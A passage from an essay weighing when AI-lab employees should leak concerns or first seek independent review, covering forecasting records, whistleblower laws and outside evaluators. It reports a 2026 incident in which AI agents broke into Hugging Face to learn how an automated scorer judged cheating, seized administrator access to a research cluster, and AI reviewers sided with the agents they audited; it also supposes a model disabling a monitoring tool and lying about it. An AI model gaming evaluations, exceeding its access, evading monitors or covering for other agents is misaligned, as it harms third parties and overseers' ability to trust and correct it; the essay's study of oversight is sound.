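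Most outside specialists disagreed with him too. They pointed out that a model trained on enormous amounts of human writing will produce human-sounding claims about feelings whether or not it has any. Outsiders could make this objection as well as insiders because it did not depend on what was in the transcripts. Lemoine told the *Post* that he had reached his conclusion as a priest rather than as a scientist, which suggests that it rested more on his idea of what a person is than on the transcripts.

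In 2023 Google opened a chatbot based on LaMDA to the public, and far more capable ones followed. Outsiders then had the same kind of evidence as Lemoine, and most specialists still doubt that these systems are sentient. Researchers have no agreed test for machine sentience, so nobody has strictly refuted him. But his case is the clearest example of private access making someone more confident without giving him better evidence about whether the system was sentient.

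### The warnings of 2024

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had co-led the team for controlling superintelligent AI. He wrote that safety had become a lower priority than products, and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. In June, the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter listed the loss of control of autonomous AI systems among the risks of AI, and argued that companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest systems.

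The events of 2026 resemble what insiders had described. On-call staff let an evaluation continue despite an alert, and two weeks later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

How much this vindicates the warnings depends on how likely such an incident was anyway. Suppose a company that neglects safety has a 90% chance of a serious incident within two years, and a company that takes ordinary care with the same technology has a 60% chance. Someone who gave the warnings a 50% chance of being right should then raise that to only 60% after an incident. These invented figures may understate the difference, but there is some evidence that careful companies have incidents too. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed in 2026 that their models had hacked real systems during tests, and Anthropic had hired many of the people who left OpenAI over safety, including Leike.

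The warnings were also two years old when the models escaped in 2026. Those models did not exist in 2024, and OpenAI had since changed its staff and policies. The people who gave the warnings had seen how managers treated requests for computing power and objections to launches, which is evidence about habits, but they could not have seen the decisions of June 2026. Many outsiders argued in 2024 that companies racing each other would cut corners, and they look equally prescient.

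Insiders' most specific warnings were their strongest. For example, outsiders could not have worked out the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements from public trends, but people who had received one knew the exact terms.

Another forecast of danger was easier to check because it gave a date. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until late 2024, wrote in 2025 that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, seemed due to arrive that year. Taylor found no strong indication that this had happened and judged the forecast "likely false". The absence of a disaster doesn't settle the question, because the forecast was about what AI could do. The break-in at Hugging Face came in July 2026 and did far less harm than Brundage had described.

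Insiders have also been wrong by being too optimistic. Redwood Research describes two misconceptions it considers common among Anthropic's staff: that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capability, and that it would avoid imposing large risks because it would follow its safety policy. The author thinks some of the leadership knew these were false and did not correct them. If so, an employee who defended Anthropic was less well informed about its intentions than a sceptical outsider, and her private evidence included what her managers had let her believe.

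### What speaking out or holding back achieved

Insiders have the least private evidence about what will happen if they act, and the record of their forecasts about this is also the thinnest. OpenAI hoped its staged release of GPT-2 would help establish norms for publishing powerful models, but other groups had already released larger language models by the time it published the full version in November 2019. A developer that holds back alone can delay a technology only until someone else releases it. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan partly to give others a test case to learn from.

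Clark also wrote in his 2024 essay that people who think AI will probably destroy humanity tend not to notice how unpopular their proposals are, or how much opposition they create. He had become wary of confident plans for one specific future, but he remained confident in one modest idea from 2019, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do.

Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down, so he lost less and achieved more than he had expected. Lemoine's disclosure made headlines around the world, but Google didn't change its view of LaMDA, and he lost his job.

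The Epoch survey suggests that such judgments go wrong because people absorbed in AI misjudge how society will respond to it. Its respondents expected the share of Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem to rise about fivefold in 2025, but it rose by about 60%. The largest misses in Kokotajlo's 2021 story were also about society, such as his prediction that AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet into separate political territories. Both he and the survey respondents did well at predicting what the technology itself would do.

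This gives the engineer reason to be more confident in her estimate of B than in her estimate of A. If she expects her logs to shock the public into demanding new rules, she is making the kind of forecast that people with her outlook have got wrong by the widest margin. Their errors have not all been in the same direction, so she has reason to be less certain about the response, rather than simply to expect a weaker one.

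### How often employees' reports hold up

Much more data on insiders' reports exists outside AI, where many companies run hotlines for employees to report misconduct. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million such reports from more than 1,000 companies. Companies whose employees used the system more later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines, which suggests that the reports were informative on the whole.

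NAVEX, the hotline company that supplied the data, publishes yearly figures showing that in recent years its typical client has substantiated a little over 40% of the reports it investigated.

If the engineer's complaint were average, she should therefore expect an investigation to confirm it slightly less than half the time. That rate is low for someone who feels certain, but well above what one would expect if employees were mostly imagining things.

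The comparison has serious limits. Most hotline reports concern matters such as harassment, theft or discrimination, where the facts are familiar and the investigator knows what would count as proof. The investigator also works for the company or is paid by it, so some true reports will go unsubstantiated. Hotline reports also allege things that have already happened, as the engineer does in claiming that the model disabled the monitoring tool. They have little bearing on whether the model is dangerous or whether a leak would help.

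### Why the record settles so little

The known cases are a biased sample of insiders' judgments. People remember a warning if a disaster follows or if the person who gave it looks foolish, and forget the rest. Suppose insiders privately raise 1,000 alarms, of which 400 are justified. If a justified alarm has a 5% chance of becoming famous and a mistaken one has a 1% chance, then on average 20 justified and 6 mistaken alarms will become famous. Someone who studied only those cases would conclude that insiders are right 77% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. If mistaken alarms were the ones more likely to become famous, insiders would look less reliable than they are.

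Published forecasts are also a biased sample. Taylor found that the predictions about 2025 in her collection mostly overestimated AI, and noted that people who expect impressive things soon are more likely to make notable predictions about them. An Anthropic engineer who expected modest progress in 2025 had no reason to announce it, and the many employees who correctly decided that a worrying log was harmless had no reason to announce that either.

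There are also too few cases to tell whether one group forecasts better than another. If one group is right 60% of the time and another 50%, a researcher would need about 390 independent graded predictions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The forecasts here number a few dozen, several come from the same person, and friends or colleagues of the forecasters did much of the grading. Unilateral acts are harder still to assess, because even a complete list of leaks and public warnings would show what happened after each one but not what would have happened if the person had kept quiet.

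## Having the evidence checked before acting

The engineer can't learn from other people's leaks and forecasts whether she has read her own logs correctly, but someone else who read the logs could tell her. The objection to discounting is strongest when nobody else can examine her evidence, so she should find out whether anyone can before relying on that objection.

The first remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose, sharing data and reasoning, fails if the disputed act is disclosure itself. It can also fail because communication takes time and money, because the people who could act may not know who the others are, or because some disagreements remain after everyone has shared their data and reasoning.

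### What the engineer can share

She can describe some evidence without revealing a secret. She could ask an outside expert how worried a lab should be if a model switched off a monitoring tool and then gave a false account of it. The answer would help her judge whether she is overreacting to that kind of behaviour, but not whether she had misread the logs. If the tool really did crash, the expert would be judging something that never happened.

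Questions about the consequences of acting are easier still. She can ask how regulators treat leaked documents, or whether a leak has ever delayed a product, without mentioning her logs. So she can get the most advice on A, the part of the judgment she has the least private evidence about. Some lab employees already talk to outsiders within such limits. Researchers Shlegeris knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but he still hears a fair amount that is not widely known.

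Other evidence is useful only to someone who can read it in full. The engineer's logs are an example, because the details show whether the model disabled the tool or the tool failed by itself. A lawyer, a regulator or an evaluator with access to the lab's systems could review them in confidence. If that person persuaded her not to leak, the information would stay private.

Any disclosure of the most dangerous evidence may do harm. The HIV experts' knowledge was of this kind, and a log that records exactly how an AI agent escaped its test environment might be too, since a reader could copy the method. But a few people can sometimes read even evidence like this. Bostrom and colleagues describe how a group of scientific journals responded to two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons. The journals agreed to screen papers for information open to misuse and to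 seek outside advice on whether to publish them. Whether disclosure is itself the act in dispute can therefore depend on who receives the evidence. Showing the logs to a regulator is a much smaller step than sending them to a journalist, which is the act the engineer is unsure about.

### What another reader adds

Suppose each of the twelve people who have read the logs will leak only if a reader outside the lab, who has seen the same evidence, also favours the leak. The errors in the readers' estimates follow the same normal distribution as everyone else's, and all the errors are independent.

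| Rule for the twelve | Harmful leak happens (V* = −1) | Beneficial leak happens (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in favour leaks | 87% | Almost 100% |
| Each must first convince a reader of her own | 26% | Almost 100% |
| All must first convince the same reader | 14% | 84% |

A second opinion prevents most mistaken leaks. Having everyone consult the same reader prevents more, but that reader's errors then block about one good leak in six.

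The reader's errors must also be independent of the engineer's, so a reader from outside the lab's culture is more useful than another colleague. Suppose all twelve employees estimate B, what the facts inside the lab add to the value of acting, at 2. Each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, and half the variance comes from shared sources. With the usual prior, they should expect B to be about 1.30. If twelve more colleagues also estimate B at 2, that figure rises only to 1.32. If instead one outsider with independent errors estimates B at 2, it rises to 1.48. If the outsider finds nothing alarming and estimates B at 0, it falls to 0.96.

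If the reader disagrees with the engineer, the engineer should lower her confidence as much as an informed person's disagreement warrants, unless she has a separate reason to trust the reader less, such as the reader's financial tie to the lab.

She should also ask what the reader disagrees with. If the reader finds the logs alarming but thinks a leak would achieve nothing, she should raise her estimate of B and lower her estimate of A. A technical expert's opinion on A may be no better than hers, so she may need one reader to assess the logs and another to assess the politics.

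### The channels in late 2026

| Channel | Who sees the evidence | What protects the employee | How independent the reader is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIWI's Third Opinion | Nobody; outside experts see a general question | Anonymity, but no legal protection | Experts have no meaningful tie to her lab |
| A lawyer at a support organisation | The lawyer | Legal privilege | Independent of the lab, but acting for her |
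| A report under SB 53 | California's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the lab | A ban on retaliation, for some safety staff | Officials are independent; managers are not |
| The EU AI Office's reporting tool | Staff of the AI Office | Anonymity, and EU whistleblower law where it applies | Independent of the lab |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, within terms agreed with the lab | Nothing specific in the published terms | Outside organisations that depend on the lab for access |

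AIWI, the whistleblowing group that surveys lab staff, developed Third Opinion with a former employee of a frontier lab. *Launching Third Opinion*, the post that announced it, says AIWI created the service partly because people may leak to find out whether their concerns are justified, and so harm a company that has done nothing wrong. According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, an employee submits a question through an anonymous form, and the staff help her remove identifying details and sharpen it. They then recruit experts, who must agree to confidentiality before seeing the question. The employee can choose or veto the experts, and AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

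In AIWI's invented example, an employee called Tom wonders whether his lab should publish its safety tests, and the answers take three weeks. AIWI doesn't guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. The engineer would get a generic answer to a vague question, but only twelve people have read her logs, so if she asked a precise question, her manager might work out that it came from one of them.

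If the answers leave her worried, AIWI can refer her to an organisation whose lawyers can hear confidential information under legal privilege. Those lawyers may not be able to interpret a model's test logs, but according to AIWI's *Contact Hub*, they can ask AIWI's experts for technical guidance.

American states have had whistleblower laws for decades, with "strongly varying degrees of effectiveness" (Ganz and Koch 2026, *AI Whistleblowing Law*). Most of these laws protect people who report law-breaking. Bullock and Arnold (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, explain that this leaves a gap, because a company can take serious risks with AI without breaking any law.

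California's SB 53 fills part of the gap. Since January 2026 it has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

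The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer is probably covered if she tests models for danger, but probably not if she builds products and happened to read the logs. Even then, California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported suspected lawbreaking. Neither law gives her a general right to send documents to a newspaper.

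The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025 that accepts anonymous reports. The EU's whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the Act from August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool, but she could hardly count on European law to stop a Californian employer from dismissing her.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect employees who report AI dangers to regulators or Congress. Center for AI Policy's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* urged Congress to pass it quickly, and LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* says stronger protection attracts surprising agreement, even from people who fought over an earlier Californian safety bill. There is no sign that Congress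 had passed the Act by late 2026. In July, AIWI wrote that the people who first notice AI risks still lacked the legal protection to speak up safely.

### Evaluators inside the labs

The newest channel came from the companies. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress, and its first proposal was to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to each lab. He said the evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic adopted this step on its own and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

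On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives them some of the resources its own researchers use, according to what each assessment needs, whereas an employee can come across things that nobody planned to show her. (At a company that restricts projects to cleared staff, employee-level access may also be narrower than it sounds.)

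Apollo's assessment covers questions close to the engineer's. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, testing claims about, among other things, whether strong safety tests can provoke a model into subverting its developers and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. If her lab had a similar arrangement and its rules let her talk to the evaluators, she could tell them which logs to ask for. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. That restriction would matter less for her evidence than for an impression of how managers behave, because the evaluators could check the logs themselves.

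OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions and when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how such a check works. On 29 July 2026, eight days after admitting that its agents had carried out the break-in, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), answers seven agreed questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, and what they did and why.

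On their first visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They questioned how OpenAI had assembled the set, and the company invited them back twice with more data. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, the contents of the agents' main message board, and answers from nine OpenAI researchers. To test how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts had small gaps, so the set covered a little over 90% of that activity.

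They established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also corrected early accounts that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. The agents had already worked out how to generate the answer to any of their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

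The investigators could not query the internal model that made up about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. The terms also excluded examining how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. The formal window ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

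Platformer points out that, by OpenAI's own account, agents then gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July, which was also outside the window METR investigated.

Shared error was a problem even for these outsiders. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. METR found that the AI readers often sided with the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that their AI readers had lied, but were not confident they would have noticed.

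METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version. METR says in its opening statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigators also admit they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again.

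One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that nobody should call such a report independent and wanted the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have. Another objected to the small team and narrow questions, and a third replied that OpenAI had at least let the investigators return when their data proved inadequate.

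These limits matter more for some conclusions than for others. An OpenAI employee who thought the agents were trying to get the solutions should probably change her mind, since the investigators had read the transcripts and had no obvious reason to favour their own explanation. An employee whose evidence concerned the training runs, or the cluster that the agents took over a few days later, should not take METR's silence as reassurance, because METR never had the chance to examine either.

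### Slow, captured or closed

An employee might still object that the channels don't work, and they can be slow. At OpenAI, the break-in came two weeks after the June alert about the message board, so an answer from Third Opinion that took three weeks would have come too late. METR and Redwood took four weeks from agreeing terms to publication to answer a narrow set of questions. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

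A reader may also be captured, meaning that the lab's interests influence the verdict. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that deferring to institutions sometimes means deferring to biased ones. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that the leak would do good, and an independent reader would judge this correctly 80% of the time. If such a reader advises against the leak, her estimate should fall to 27%. But if there is an even chance that the lab has captured the reader, and a captured reader always advises against, her estimate should fall only to 50%. Advice in favour would still raise it to 86%, just as it would from a reader she knew to be independent. She can therefore learn much more from a possibly captured reader who supports the leak than from one who opposes it.

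If a channel is closed to her or nobody replies, she has no verdict. She shouldn't treat this as opposition, because the recipient may never have looked at the evidence, but it doesn't make the leak a better idea either. Her estimate of the leak's value should stay the same, including any discount she should apply because colleagues have also seen the logs.

### When waiting is worthwhile

Whether to wait for a verdict depends on how much the delay costs and how much harm a mistaken act could do. Suppose again that the leak has a 60% chance of doing good, worth 1, and a 40% chance of doing harm, worth −h. Acting now is worth 0.6 − 0.4h on average. If she first consults an independent reader who is right 80% of the time, and acts only if the reader agrees, the value is

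0.48 × (1 − d) − 0.08h,

where d is the share of the benefit that she loses by waiting.

| Harm if the act is a mistake (h) | Value of acting now | Value of checking first, if waiting costs nothing | Share of the benefit she can lose before checking stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 | None |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 42% |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0.24 | 50% |
| 10 | −3.40 | 0 | One reader is not enough |

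In the first row she would act whatever the reader advised, so she gains nothing by waiting and may lose by it. A confidential report to a regulator might be such a case, because officials can examine a mistaken report and drop it. She has little reason to delay the report, and it may bring her the second opinion she needs before doing anything more drastic.

If a mistaken leak would do 3 units of harm, an employee shouldn't leak on her own judgment, but she can reasonably leak once an independent reader agrees. The check can therefore allow a good leak as well as prevent a bad one. If the harm would be 10 units, she would need two independent readers to agree.

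A mistake does less harm if somebody can undo it, though Bostrom and colleagues note that even reversible mistakes waste resources and may do damage before anyone notices. Publishing a document can't be undone, which makes h larger. But the event she wants to prevent may be irreversible too. A company can withdraw a product it has launched, but not an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. If the lab plans to release the weights on Friday, waiting until Monday to act may eliminate the whole benefit.

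Sometimes the people who could act can all hold off together. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines that most of them accepted. They could wait because they would still be able to run the experiments afterwards. The engineer could similarly ask for a two-week delay to the launch, which would have some downside for the lab but would be easy to reverse.

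An employee who overestimates the benefit of leaking information is likely to overestimate the harm of waiting too. To guard against this, she can ask an outside expert how quickly the danger could grow, which reveals nothing confidential. She can also decide, before she consults anyone, how long she will wait and what answer would change her mind.

The EU's whistleblower directive puts a version of this compromise into law. It protects a person who goes public if she reported the breach first and the authorities took no appropriate action in time, usually within three months. She can skip the wait if she has reasonable grounds to believe the danger is imminent or the damage irreversible. The test covers urgency and reversibility, but she would still have to judge for herself how much harm the disclosure might do.
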